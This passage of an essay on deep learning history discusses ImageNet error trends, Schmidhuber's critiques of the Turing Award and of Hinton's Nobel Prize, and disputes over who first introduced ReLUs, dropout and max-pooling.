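| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |

AlexNet gained about four times as many points as the previous year's winner, but the comparison is shaky because there is only one earlier interval and the organisers changed some of the categories between contests. The relative improvements in the last column are more informative, and the one in 2014 was larger than the one in 2012. Progress sped up in 2012 and stayed faster for at least two more years, as you would expect if a whole field had started working on a better method.

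### The prizes

The dispute became more bitter once prizes were involved. The 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, went to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning. Schmidhuber published a critique of the award in June 2020 and a longer report in 2022.

His complaints about AlexNet concern credit for its parts. He writes that the 2012 paper used ReLUs and dropout without citing earlier work on either. He traces ReLUs to Fukushima in 1969 and regards dropout as a variant of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. He also objects that the paper did not cite Fukushima's convolutional design of 1979. The 2017 reprint partly meets this objection by citing Fukushima's 1980 paper on that design. It also cites Linnainmaa's 1976 paper on backpropagation, but not Hanson's work or Fukushima's 1969 paper.

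Finding the first example of a technique is hard, even for a specialist. In the 2021 SwissCognitive interview, Schmidhuber credited ReLUs to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1973 and max-pooling to Juyang Weng and colleagues in 1993. In the updated version of his DanNet post, he cites Fukushima in 1969 for ReLUs and a Japanese speech network of 1990 for max-pooling. An honest author can miss an old paper, and credit for being first may change when someone finds an earlier one.

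Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, mainly for work done in the 1980s. Hinton's work was on the Boltzmann machine, which led to the building block of the 2006 pretraining method. He jokingly ended his summary for the Computer History Museum of who did what on AlexNet with "and I got the Nobel Prize", which could suggest that the prize was for AlexNet.

Schmidhuber has also written a critique of this Nobel Prize. In the 2026 essay he cites that critique alongside his claims for Ivakhnenko and Lapa, and again when he compares Hinton's deep belief nets with his own 1991 stack. The Nobel dispute is therefore about who deserves credit for early networks and for pretraining, and has little to do with whether DanNet or AlexNet came first.

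In June 2026 Schmidhuber published another essay on his work of 1991, with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI. In *Five Months in Munich*, a reply written with the help of AI, akmaier accepts a rule that Schmidhuber himself proposed, that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and whoever makes it popular should get credit only for that. akmaier adds that making an idea work reliably at scale is a separate contribution, which often takes decades and thousands of people.

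The rule is useful for 1991 but does not distinguish between the candidates of 2010 to 2012, because IDSIA and the Toronto group both made older ideas work.
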